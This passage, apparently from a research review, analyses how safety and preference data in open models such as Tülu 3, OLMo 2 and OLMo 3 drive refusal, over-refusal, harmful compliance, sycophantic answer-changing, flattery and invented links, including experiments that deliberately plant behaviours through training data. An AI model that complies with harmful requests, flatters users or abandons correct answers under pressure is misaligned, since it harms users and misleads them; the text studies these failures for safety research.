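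Most of the fall in Tülu 3's safety average after SFT came from adversarial requests. After SFT, the 8B model refused 98.4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, and 88.3% of those in Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreak prompts. After DPO and reinforcement learning, the final model refused 94.7% and 62.0%. A developer who judged the safety data only by the SFT checkpoint would overestimate how well the final model resists jailbreak prompts.

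Ordinary instructions don't seem to be a good substitute for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that models learn to refuse in response to harmless features that happen to accompany harmful requests. For example, "drop" and "execute" can sound threatening but are also ordinary database commands. If the training data contain such words only in prompts the model should refuse, the words become a cue for refusal.

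To counter this, the researchers extracted the triggers from the harmful training data and used them to build 248 harmless examples. They compared these with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. Across several training methods, the Alpaca data led to strong over-refusal, while the trigger-based examples kept it much lower. The two sets differ in both size and content, but the smaller set did better, so its advantage can't come from having more examples.

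Another possible factor is the share of general data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that during the development of a small Portuguese model, over-refusal nearly doubled as general data fell from about 49% of the safety-training mix to 10.6%. But the share fell because the developers had added refusals, so the number of refusals could equally be the cause. The development tests also used only 34 prompts to measure over-refusal.

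The developers then designed a cleaner test, with six runs that kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples constant while the general share rose from 10% to 60%. Even this design can't completely isolate the effect of the share, because reaching 60% takes about 2,700 general examples instead of 200, which more than doubles the dataset. Keeping the total constant instead would mean removing refusals as the general share rises.

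The open releases Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 include nearly equal numbers of safety examples, but those examples make up very different shares of their training data. Comparing the finished models could not show whether the share matters, because their base models and the rest of their data also differ. Retraining OLMo 3 with Tülu 3's share of safety examples would be a better test.

### One thousand selected examples

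If the content of safety examples matters so much, a small, carefully chosen dataset might be enough. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested this on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They then gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each instruction with a written safety policy for its topic, and the model produced reasoning and a response.

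GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant policy, and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three, and Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000, balanced across topics and sources. They then fine-tuned five smaller models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The safety score is the average share of responses that a classifier marked as safe on four tests, and the reasoning score is the average over five tests of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge.

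| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Safety rose by an average of 40.0 percentage points and reasoning fell by 1.1. The safety gains were largest for the smallest models, which started with the lowest scores. The reasoning changes are harder to interpret because one of the five tests has only 30 questions. Two extra errors on that test account for 1.3 of the 3.0 points that the 7B model lost.

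The main results leave out over-refusal, but Wang and colleagues noticed signs of it on XSTest. They had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure, and kept 915 examples after filtering. These look-alikes helped here as well. Adding such examples to the training data reduced over-refusal from 31.1% to 21.9%, averaged over two models, though the safety score fell slightly, from 94.0 to 90.3.

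Wang and colleagues added safety data to existing models, so their results show how much 1,000 examples can correct, but not why the models were unsafe in the first place.

### What changes along with a dataset

Replacing one safety dataset with another can change the topics, prompt format, style, refusal wording, quality and size all at once. For example, models trained on STAR-1's 1,000 examples scored higher on safety than models trained on the 40,000 in SafeChain, an earlier dataset for reasoning models. The difference was 19.0 points for the 1.5B model and 22.7 for the 7B model. This is good evidence that more data doesn't necessarily make a model safer, but it doesn't identify what made STAR-1 better.

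Narrower comparisons come closer to isolating the cause. Going from 1,000 random SafeChain examples to all 40,000 raised the safety score by only 5.2 and 3.5 points in the same two models, so size seems to matter little for that dataset. Wang and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 STAR-1 examples that GPT-4o had scored lower, and these models averaged 11.9 points less on safety than those trained on the best 1,000. Both sets came from the same pipeline and were the same size, so the difference probably reflects the quality GPT-4o was scoring, or something closely related to it.

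Style can matter even when the prompts and final answers are identical. Wang and colleagues removed the written reasoning from STAR-1 and repeated the training. This lowered the safety score by 18.5 points across three reasoning models but raised it by 3.6 points across three ordinary instruction-tuned models. A safety dataset can therefore look better or worse depending on whether its style suits the model, and an ablation on one kind of model may not predict the result on another.

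Prompt format had a similar effect in the older experiments. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful requests phrased as questions, some on requests phrased as instructions, and some on an even mixture. Models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the others. Removing a dataset of instructions might therefore reduce safety on a test that uses instructions, even if the remaining data cover the same dangerous topics in question form.

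A dataset's name is also an unreliable guide to what it teaches. Bianchi and colleagues tested Guanaco, a model trained on conversations from the Open Assistant project without a dedicated safety dataset. It gave unsafe responses to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for the Alpaca model. They inferred that the Open Assistant data included some safety examples, though Guanaco's standard prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, may also have made its responses safer.

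Tülu 3's general data include Open Assistant conversations and a much larger set of WildChat conversations with GPT-4. Refusals in either set could help explain why the model trained without the safety datasets still refused many harmful requests. Removing WildChat alone did not lower the safety average, but that model could still learn to refuse from the safety datasets. A run without WildChat or the safety datasets would show whether WildChat can partly replace them, but Lambert and colleagues' ablation table does not include one.

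## Removing or relabeling preference pairs that reward harmful compliance

Tülu 3's safety average falls mostly during preference training, but its preference data has no separate safety dataset that an experimenter could leave out. Any preference pairs that weaken a model's refusals are mixed in with hundreds of thousands of others, so an experimenter has to find them before testing their effect. Xiao and Aranguri ranked OLMo 2 7B's 378,341 preference pairs by estimated contribution to one harmful behavior, removed or relabeled the top-ranked pairs, and repeated DPO.

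### How OLMo 2 learned to comply

OLMo 2's preference pairs came from an automated process much like Tülu 3's, with a pool of 20 language models. If one model complied with a harmful request and another refused, GPT-4o's grades determined which response training would reward. Tülu 3's grading left out safety, and if OLMo 2's did too, a refusal would usually have looked less helpful than an answer. That probably explains why some pairs reward compliance, although Xiao and Aranguri don't test this explanation.

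The researchers found the harmful behavior without searching for it. They randomly sampled real user prompts and preference pairs, and measured how closely the change between the SFT and DPO models' responses to each prompt resembled the difference between the two responses in each pair. Then they grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. In one group, the DPO model used more bold text than the SFT model. In another, it gave longer replies to short greetings. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. In the matching training pairs, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

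Some of these requests ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, which Xiao and Aranguri call a distractor. They collected 120 such requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. The SFT model almost never gave a harmful response, with or without the distractor. The DPO model's rate was 7.63% with the distractor and low without it. The 32B model reached 25% with distractors. A safety test that used only plain harmful requests would miss most of these harmful responses.

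Much of the harm seems mild, so the 7.63% doesn't mean that the model gives out dangerous information that often. One example prompt asks for something hurtful to say to one's parents, and a training pair that closely matched the behavior asks for a mock-medieval insult. The judge scored each response from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counted as harmful. It agreed with a human annotator on 90.6% of 500 responses, so the scoring is reasonably reliable.

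### Ranking pairs by their activations

As a language model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token. Let $\bar{a}(x, y)$ be one layer's activations, averaged over the tokens of response $y$, when the SFT model reads prompt $x$ followed by $y$. For a prompt that the SFT and DPO models answer differently, Xiao and Aranguri compute a behavior vector $v_b$. For each preference pair $d$, they compute a pair vector $v_d$:

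$$
v_b = \bar{a}(x, y_{\mathrm{DPO}}) - \bar{a}(x, y_{\mathrm{SFT}}), \qquad v_d = \bar{a}(x_d, y_c) - \bar{a}(x_d, y_r)
$$

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$
\mathrm{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b \rVert \, \lVert v_d \rVert}
$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if each vector had two numbers instead of thousands, a behavior vector of (3, 4) and a pair vector of (4, 3) would give a score of 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Relabeling the pair would change its vector to (−4, −3) and its score to −0.96. The score does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so a pair whose responses barely differ can rank as high as one whose responses differ greatly.

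DPO trains a model to favor the chosen response, so a preference pair should strengthen a behavior if the pair's vector points in the direction of that behavior, but only retraining can test this.

A single behavior vector would reflect the details of one prompt, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged 150 of them into a probing vector, or probe. They had the language model Grok 4.1 write 8,000 harmful requests, sampled 100 responses per model with and without a distractor, and kept the 150 requests that drew toxic responses only from the DPO model and only with the distractor. The test requests came from real users, so overlap between the two sets of prompts can't explain the probe's success.

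As a check, the researchers added the probe, multiplied by 2, to the SFT model's activations at layer 20. The harmful response rate rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a distractor and hardly changed on requests without one. The probe therefore seems to represent harmful responses to requests with a distractor, rather than harmfulness in general.

For comparison, Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs in four other ways. The vector bank keeps the 150 vectors separate and scores a pair by its highest similarity to any of them. LESS, an existing method, compares gradients, the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on each example. They adapted it to DPO by training a LoRA on 5% of the pairs and comparing each pair's gradient with the gradients for the same 150 prompts, with the harmful response marked as chosen. In the toxicity ranking, a language model rates the toxicity of both responses,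 and a pair ranks high if the chosen one is much more toxic than the rejected one. The last ranking works the same way, except that the language model gives high ratings only to responses that are both harmful and faithful to the user's instructions. The probe ranking was over ten times cheaper than LESS or the toxicity judge.

### Harmful response rates after the edits

The table gives harmful response rates in percent. The rate for the unedited DPO run is 7.63%.

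| Ranking | Removed 3,000 | Removed 12,000 | Removed 30,000 | Relabeled 3,000 | Relabeled 12,000 | Relabeled 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Toxicity and instructions | 3.17 | 3.52 | 4.25 | 7.42 | 6.27 | 2.53 |
| Vector bank | 4.98 | 5.86 | 4.52 | 6.52 | 6.34 | 1.77 |
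| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Random removal should have little effect, so the range of its results, from 6.67% to 8.18%, suggests that differences of about a point between runs may be noise.

Under every ranking, removing the top 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, lowered the rate of harmful compliance to between 3.17% and 5.13%. This is the best evidence that the pairs cause the behavior. The rankings use different kinds of information, so the result doesn't depend on whether activations or gradients are the right thing to measure.

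The case for the probe is weaker. Removing 30,000 pairs with it gave the lowest rate, but the judge's plain toxicity ranking achieved 87% of that reduction by removing only 3,000. A developer who wanted to fix this behavior while deleting as little data as possible would have done better with the judge.

The behavior was also a favorable test for the probe. Xiao and Aranguri noticed it because its prompts closely matched some training pairs in activation space, and they later used the same kind of similarity to rank the pairs. A behavior without such a match to the pairs that caused it would probably not have appeared in their groups. A related detector did much worse on sycophancy in OLMo 3.

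No edit eliminated the behavior. Removing 30,000 pairs still left the rate at 2.86%, while the SFT model's was close to zero. The ranking may have missed some of the responsible pairs, or training on the remaining data may produce a general habit of following instructions that sometimes overrides a refusal.

### Comparison with random edits

Xiao and Aranguri report a 63% reduction from removing 30,000 pairs with the probe and a 78% reduction from relabeling them. Both figures are relative to the unedited model. The reductions are 57% and 67% relative to the random edits in the table.

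The probe beats random removal by 3.8 percentage points and random relabeling by 3.3. So although relabeling produced the safer model, it gives no stronger evidence that the selected pairs were responsible. At 12,000 pairs, relabeling with the probe did worse than relabeling at random (6.33% compared with 5.16%), so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the probe doesn't work for relabeling.

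Relabeling the top 3,000 pairs left the rate above 6% under every ranking, while removing the same pairs cut it to about 5% or less. This is puzzling because, in theory, relabeling should have the stronger effect.

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labeled pairs to overcome the noise in the others. This can't be the whole explanation, since removing pairs adds no correctly labeled ones and still worked better than relabeling. The minimum would also have to depend on the ranking, because relabeling 12,000 pairs was enough with LESS but not with the probe. All five rankings show the same pattern at 3,000 pairs, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the cause is unclear.

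LESS did worse when more pairs were removed. Removing its top 12,000 pairs gave a rate of 3.10%, but removing its top 30,000 gave 5.78%. Xiao and Aranguri propose that gradients measure how sensitive the loss is to individual pairs, and that this measure becomes unreliable for pairs less similar to the target behavior. They suggest that activations reflect the meaning of the responses and remain informative further down the ranking.

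An unreliable ranking would explain why removing another 18,000 pairs didn't improve the model further, but not why it made the model worse. The top 30,000 pairs include the top 12,000, so if the other 18,000 were just irrelevant, the rate should have stayed near 3.1%. Removing them could have done damage if many of them taught refusal, but then relabeling them should have done damage too, and with LESS the rate after relabeling was almost the same for 12,000 pairs (2.57%) as for 30,000 (2.51%). An unlucky training run is at least as plausible, and repeating the two removal runs with several seeds would show whether removing the extra pairs really makes the model worse.

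### The cost in other abilities

The next table covers the edits to 30,000 pairs. GSM8K tests grade-school math, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the XSTest column gives the percentage of safe prompts the model refused.

| Model | GSM8K | IFEval | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| DPO on all pairs | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| DPO, random pairs removed | 72.0 | 70.6 | 8.8 |
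| DPO, probe's top pairs removed | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| DPO, random pairs relabeled | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |
| DPO, probe's top pairs relabeled | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |

Removal did not measurably reduce math or instruction-following performance. Relabeling the probe's pairs reduced math performance about as much as relabeling random ones, so the loss seems to come from relabeling so much data rather than from the particular pairs. The same is true of over-refusal. Whether Xiao and Aranguri removed or relabeled the probe's pairs, the model refused one more of the 250 safe prompts than when they made the same edit to random pairs.

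The baseline's 6.8% on XSTest may also be low by chance. The rate rose to between 7.2% and 8.8% after random removal, which has no obvious reason to make the model refuse more safe prompts. If a typical unedited run is closer to 8%, removing the probe's pairs increases over-refusal by only about one point.

### Removing whole source models

Each response came from a known model, so Xiao and Aranguri could also look for the models that had contributed most to the harmful behavior. For each ranking, they picked the four models with the largest share of their chosen responses in the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair that included a response from any of the four. The vector bank's ranking led them to remove pairs with responses from two InternLM models, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o. This lowered the harmful response rate to 1.17%, the lowest of any edit, and the math score rose slightly, to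 74.2%.

This 85% reduction is weaker evidence about those four models than it seems. Between 1.1% and 1.4% of their chosen responses are in the top 3,000, compared with 0.8% of all chosen responses, so they are over-represented by less than a factor of two. The edit also removed far more data than the other edits did. The four models wrote 92,622 of the chosen responses, so removing those pairs alone cut at least a quarter of the dataset, and the edit also removed pairs in which one of their responses was rejected.

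The size of the cut may explain part of the difference between rankings:

| Ranking used to pick the four models | Chosen responses from those models | Harmful response rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 32,099 | 3.03% |
| LESS | 49,159 | 3.28% |
| Vector bank | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| Probe | 99,004 | 2.33% |

The two largest cuts gave the two lowest rates. A suitable control would remove four other models that contributed a similar number of responses, but Xiao and Aranguri don't report one. Their advice to audit the models that generate preference data is sensible, though this experiment can't show which models caused the behavior.

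### Safety losses on newer preference data

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made a similar edit with newer data and larger models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B on OLMo 3's preference data (Dolci), and Tülu 3 70B on its own preference mix. Their unedited baselines are new DPO runs rather than the published checkpoints, which makes the comparison fairer.

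This is not an independent replication, because Aranguri is an author of both papers. Aranguri works at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, and Goodfire researchers did most of the work on the second paper.

Before training, Bhalla and colleagues inspected Dolci with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. The differences between the features of the chosen and rejected responses closely predicted how Llama's responses would change during DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). Some groups of pairs favored compliance with unsafe requests, so the researchers expected the model to become less safe.

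To find pairs that reward harmful compliance in the safety experiments, they used a simpler method. They took the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts as a direction associated with refusal, and scored each response by how far its activations pointed in that direction. They then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal relative to the chosen one, which is about 13,000 pairs for Dolci.

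Their other main method, reward shaping, keeps all the pairs and adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$
L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \Delta + \lambda (s_c - s_r)\right)
$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary loss, $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is a negative constant. Suppose $\lambda$ is −2, the chosen response complies with a score of −1, and the rejected one refuses with a score of 1. Reward shaping then adds a term of 4, so the pair's loss at the first step is 0.018 instead of 0.693, and the pair has almost no effect on the model. If the chosen response is the refusal, the added term is −4, and the pair's gradient is about twice as large as usual.

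Each cell below gives the average harmful response rate, then the share of harmless requests in WildJailbreak's adversarial style that the model did not answer. The last two columns show the best setting Bhalla and colleagues found for each method.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | DPO, 5% of pairs removed | DPO, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 11.2% | 21.7% / 1.2% | 15.6% / 4.0% | 4.0% / 15.6% |
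| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 10.4% | 13.2% / 2.0% | 5.8% / 6.8% | 1.4% / 19.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 10.0% | 14.3% / 0.0% | 5.1% / 2.4% | 3.4% / 3.6% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% / 11.6% | 19.7% / 2.4% | 5.0% / 6.0% | 0.3% / 14.4% |

Ordinary DPO made all four models more harmful, though the increase for OLMo 3 7B was small. It also made them answer harmless requests much more often, so some of the increase in harmfulness comes from the general shift from refusal to compliance that appears in many of these experiments.

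Removing 5% of the pairs brought the harmful response rate back to the SFT level in Llama and below it in the other three models. All four still answered more harmless requests than their SFT checkpoints did. This suggests that a small share of the pairs causes the whole safety loss, and that the remaining pairs can make a model safer. It could also explain why Tülu 3 became less safe during DPO.

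The table includes no run with 5% of the pairs removed at random. But random removal lowered the rate by at most one point in the OLMo 2 experiment, and the drops here range from 6 to 15 points, so shorter training is unlikely to explain them. The method may not need activations. A text classifier that flags pairs where the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses might find much the same pairs, and Bhalla and colleagues don't compare the two approaches in these safety experiments.

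Reward shaping gave even lower harmful response rates, but in three of the four models it raised over-refusal above the SFT level. OLMo 3 7B failed to answer about a fifth of the harmless requests. Like relabeling, reward shaping also trains the model toward refusal, so its larger effect is not better evidence about the original pairs.

### Why opposing pairs don't prevent the behavior

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study from the MATS research program, used a different test and found a similar pattern in OLMo 3 7B's checkpoints. It used 43,960 questions that each set two values, such as privacy and openness, against each other, and ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers favored them. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The test overlaps with ordinary refusal tests because refusing was the clearest way to express many of those values.

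The researchers also object to ranking training examples. In one test case, the model began affirming a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO. When the researchers applied Xiao and Aranguri's method, the highest-scoring pair favored compliance and the lowest-scoring pair favored refusal. Every ranking has a highest-scoring pair, so finding one doesn't explain why the pairs that favored refusal failed to prevent the behavior.

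OLMo 2's data also contains pairs that reward refusal, which Xiao and Aranguri found by grouping the data. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the pairs that most strongly favored compliance and retrained, the remaining data no longer made the models more harmful, so the balance between the two kinds of pairs seems to matter. But nobody has measured how many pairs of one kind offset one pair of the other. An experimenter could measure this by holding the compliant pairs constant and adding refusal pairs in steps.

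### Planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately planted behaviors, which gives them a partial positive control. In one case, they taught Llama 3.1 8B to use the word "goblin" in its explanations. They rewrote about 87,000 SFT responses to include the word and created 13,680 preference pairs in which only the chosen response used it. Each set is roughly 5% of its dataset. The trained model then mentioned goblins in half of its responses to a set of benchmark tasks.

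The researchers had to edit both the SFT data and the preference data, because planting the habit in the preference data alone worked only with training settings that damaged the model's other abilities. This fits the idea that DPO mostly strengthens behaviors the SFT model already shows sometimes.

The researchers then repeated DPO on the planted data with several countermeasures, including reward shaping and leaving the words that expressed the trait out of training. Another countermeasure added a request for goblins to the training prompts, so that the model could learn to mention them when asked rather than by default. These methods substantially reduced the planted behaviors, but leaving words out was less reliable for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, which don't depend on a few specific words.

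This shows that the countermeasures can suppress a known behavior, but finding an unknown cause is harder. Bhalla and colleagues knew each trait in advance and wrote examples of it to build a detector. They didn't try removing whole pairs, because deleting all the planted ones would have amounted to an ordinary DPO run. A stricter test would keep the people doing the ranking from knowing which pairs were planted and count how many they recover.

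### Behaviors that survived the edits

The same paper describes narrower behaviors that became stronger when Llama 3.1 8B trained on Dolci, and that the edits only partly fixed.

| Behavior | After SFT | After DPO | Best result, pairs removed | Best result, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links in 100 responses about sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise for pseudo-physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | not reported | 1.80 |
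| Naming the benchmark that a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Features of crude fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | not reported |

The invented links are the most surprising case. Bhalla and colleagues asked the model for authoritative resources on sensitive topics and counted the web addresses that didn't work. They removed 9,732 pairs, nearly 4% of Dolci, whose chosen response contained a link. If the model had learned to invent links by imitating those responses, this should have eliminated most of the increase in invented links, but it eliminated only about 15%. Perhaps DPO teaches the model to give longer lists of resources, and the model adds links because it already learned to during SFT. Removing links from the SFT data as well would test this.

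The physics test used questions with fake equations, and a language model scored how much each response praised the user's question. The strongest reward shaping reversed about 44% of the increase. Bhalla and colleagues report that, of the changes in these four behaviors, only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, so the apparent improvement on physics may be due to chance.

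They suspect that such narrow behaviors are hard to separate from broader ones. A model that learns to sound encouraging everywhere will also flatter someone with a nonsensical theory of photons, even if the training data doesn't include that exact example. The fan fiction case also suggests that editing one training stage may not be enough. Removing the relevant preference pairs hardly helped, and they later found many more similar examples in the SFT data, which their edit had left in place.

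## Regenerating preference pairs to find the source of sycophancy

Sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 also persists after the removal of tens of thousands of selected preference pairs. Blank and colleagues got a much clearer result by keeping the prompts and changing which models wrote the responses.

### The test and its wording

The test of sycophantic agreement uses 1,000 questions drawn from the 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 questions that all 49 checkpoints in the study answered correctly. These questions lean toward subjects such as marketing and high-school psychology.

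Averaged over 11 objections, the OLMo 3 7B SFT model changed 12% of its answers and the DPO model changed 32%, but the rates varied widely between objections. One wording made the SFT model change 65% of its answers and the DPO model 92%, while another changed none at either stage. The rate rose during DPO for every objection except that one, so the increase doesn't depend on one unusual phrase.

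Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a specific wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The SFT model gave in to these 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%. They exclude these objections from the main rate and argue that this doesn't matter because their findings concern differences between models. But when the rate is already near 100% after SFT, these objections can't reveal an increase during DPO. The main result is therefore about objections that offer no alternative answer.

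### Two ways of making preference pairs

OLMo 3's preference data has three parts. For 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from a pool written by 23 open models. Another 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations. The remaining 125,000 come from delta learning, a method that needs no judge. A strong model (here Qwen3 32B) writes every chosen response, and a weak model (Qwen3 0.6B) writes every rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is very good.

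Blank and colleagues repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint on each of the two large parts alone. The judged pairs raised sycophantic agreement to 21%, an increase less than half as large as the full dataset's. The delta learning pairs raised it to 38% according to the detailed results, or 35% according to the paper's main text. They raised it more than the full dataset did, with half of the data and so about half of the training steps.

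### Changing the teachers

The researchers then generated new responses to the delta learning prompts with nine teacher models and trained 15 more students. The table shows four of the teacher pairs in both directions, with each teacher's own rate of sycophantic agreement in parentheses. The SFT checkpoint's rate was 12.5%.

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
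| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

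The students don't simply copy the teacher whose responses DPO favors. With the original Qwen3 pair, the student gives in almost three times as often as the more sycophantic teacher. With Llama 3.1 8B as the chosen teacher, the student gives in half as often as that teacher. How often a student gives in seems to depend on how the two teachers differ.

Training a model to prefer a tiny model's responses is not a practical way to reduce sycophancy. The student of the reversed Qwen3 pair scored only 0.6%, but its MMLU accuracy was 39%, down from the SFT model's 56%, partly because 21% of its replies contained no readable answer within the 16 tokens allowed. It also still gave in 82% of the time when an objection named a wrong option.

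### Why the ratio between the teachers should matter

Suppose teacher $C$ writes every chosen response and teacher $R$ every rejected one. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that they write response $y$ to a given prompt. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, one from each teacher, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$
\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\left(\ln \frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln \frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)
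$$

DPO models the same probability as $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $r(y) = \beta \ln (\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ is the implicit reward for a response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the two expressions match. That happens when $r(y)$ equals $\ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the trained model satisfies

$$
\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}
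$$

DPO therefore favors whatever the chosen teacher writes more often than the rejected one, whether or not it makes the response better. For example, suppose the chosen teacher ends 30% of its responses with an offer of further help, the rejected teacher 10%, and the SFT model 50%. If nothing else distinguishes the responses and $\beta$ is 1, DPO multiplies the odds of such an ending by (0.3/0.1)/(0.7/0.9), or 3.9. The student then makes the offer 79% of the time, far more often than either teacher. This kind of exaggeration could explain why the original Qwen3 pair produced a student more sycophantic than both of its teachers.

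Blank and colleagues approximate the log-ratio for whole responses as $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement. This gives $\ln(13.6/0.6) \approx 3.1$ for the original pair and −3.1 for the reversed pair.

The largest gap in the approximation is that the rates come from conversations where the user objects, while the training pairs contain almost no objections. The derivation shows what DPO rewards on the training prompts, but only an experiment can show whether the effect carries over to a user who objects. Even for the test conversations, the exact formula would compare the odds of giving in, not the rates. For the OLMo 2 teachers, the log-ratio is 0.54 for rates and 0.85 for odds. The formula also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which a single pass over the data may not do. Finally, OLMo 3's version of DPO divides the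 log-probabilities by response length, which the derivation doesn't account for.

Despite this, the predictor accounts for about three quarters of the variation in sycophantic agreement across the students ($R^2 = 0.76$). The students trained on the judged pairs and on the full dataset also fit the pattern. For these students, each side's rate is the average over the models that wrote its responses.

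But much of the fit depends on Qwen3 0.6B, whose sycophancy rate of 0.6% produces the most extreme ratios. Leaving out the six students that had it as a teacher lowers $R^2$ to about 0.18, as calculated from the published rates. For example, the two other Qwen3 students in the table were trained on responses from the 4B and 14B models, which are almost equally sycophantic, with the 4B model slightly more so. Yet the student was much more sycophantic when the 14B model wrote the chosen responses.

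The teachers' size or general quality could also explain this result. In the Qwen3 and Llama families, students gave in more often when the larger teacher wrote the chosen responses. But in the OLMo 2 pair, the smaller teacher is more sycophantic, and choosing its responses produced a more sycophantic student than choosing the larger teacher's. The difference was only 6 points, with one training run in each direction. So the teachers' sycophancy may matter, but something else about them clearly does too. A cleaner test would use two copies of one model as teachers, with one fine-tuned to give in more often.

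### The same effect in Tülu 3

In Tülu 3's published 8B checkpoints, the sycophancy rate falls from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after reinforcement learning. DPO on the two Qwen3 teachers' responses to the same prompts instead raised it to 27.0%, and DPO on OLMo 3's full preference dataset raised it to 28.6%. The effect therefore also occurs in a model with a different base and different SFT data.

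The effect disappears when the objection names a wrong option. The Tülu 3 SFT model then gives in 71% of the time, the published DPO model 61%, and the two retrained models 60% and 61%. These rates are well below 100%, so a ceiling can't explain the missing effect this time. The wording of the objection changes which models look more sycophantic, contrary to the claim that wording doesn't affect the study's results.

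### Other training objectives

To test whether the sycophancy was specific to DPO, Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint on the same data with six other preference methods that also learn from responses marked as worse (KTO, APO-Zero, APO-Down, IPO, ORPO and SimPO). The resulting models gave in 32% to 45% of the time, at least as often as the original DPO model. ORPO and SimPO don't use a reference model, so the reference model can't be causing the effect.

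The differences between these methods are less informative because the researchers used a learning rate eight times higher for ORPO than for DPO, and because 49% of the APO-Down model's test replies and 27% of the IPO model's had no readable answer.

Ordinary SFT on the chosen responses alone raised sycophantic agreement to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. This fits the idea that the contrast with worse responses causes most of DPO's increase. But imitating the chosen responses is enough to make a model noticeably more sycophantic.

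### Looking for the responsible pairs

A search of OLMo 3's preference data found few, if any, pairs that openly reward giving in to the user and could be removed to reduce sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations. A text search of these for user corrections, followed by a check with a language model, left 11 examples about facts. In those, the user typically asked for missing facts, both responses complied, and the chosen one was simply better written.

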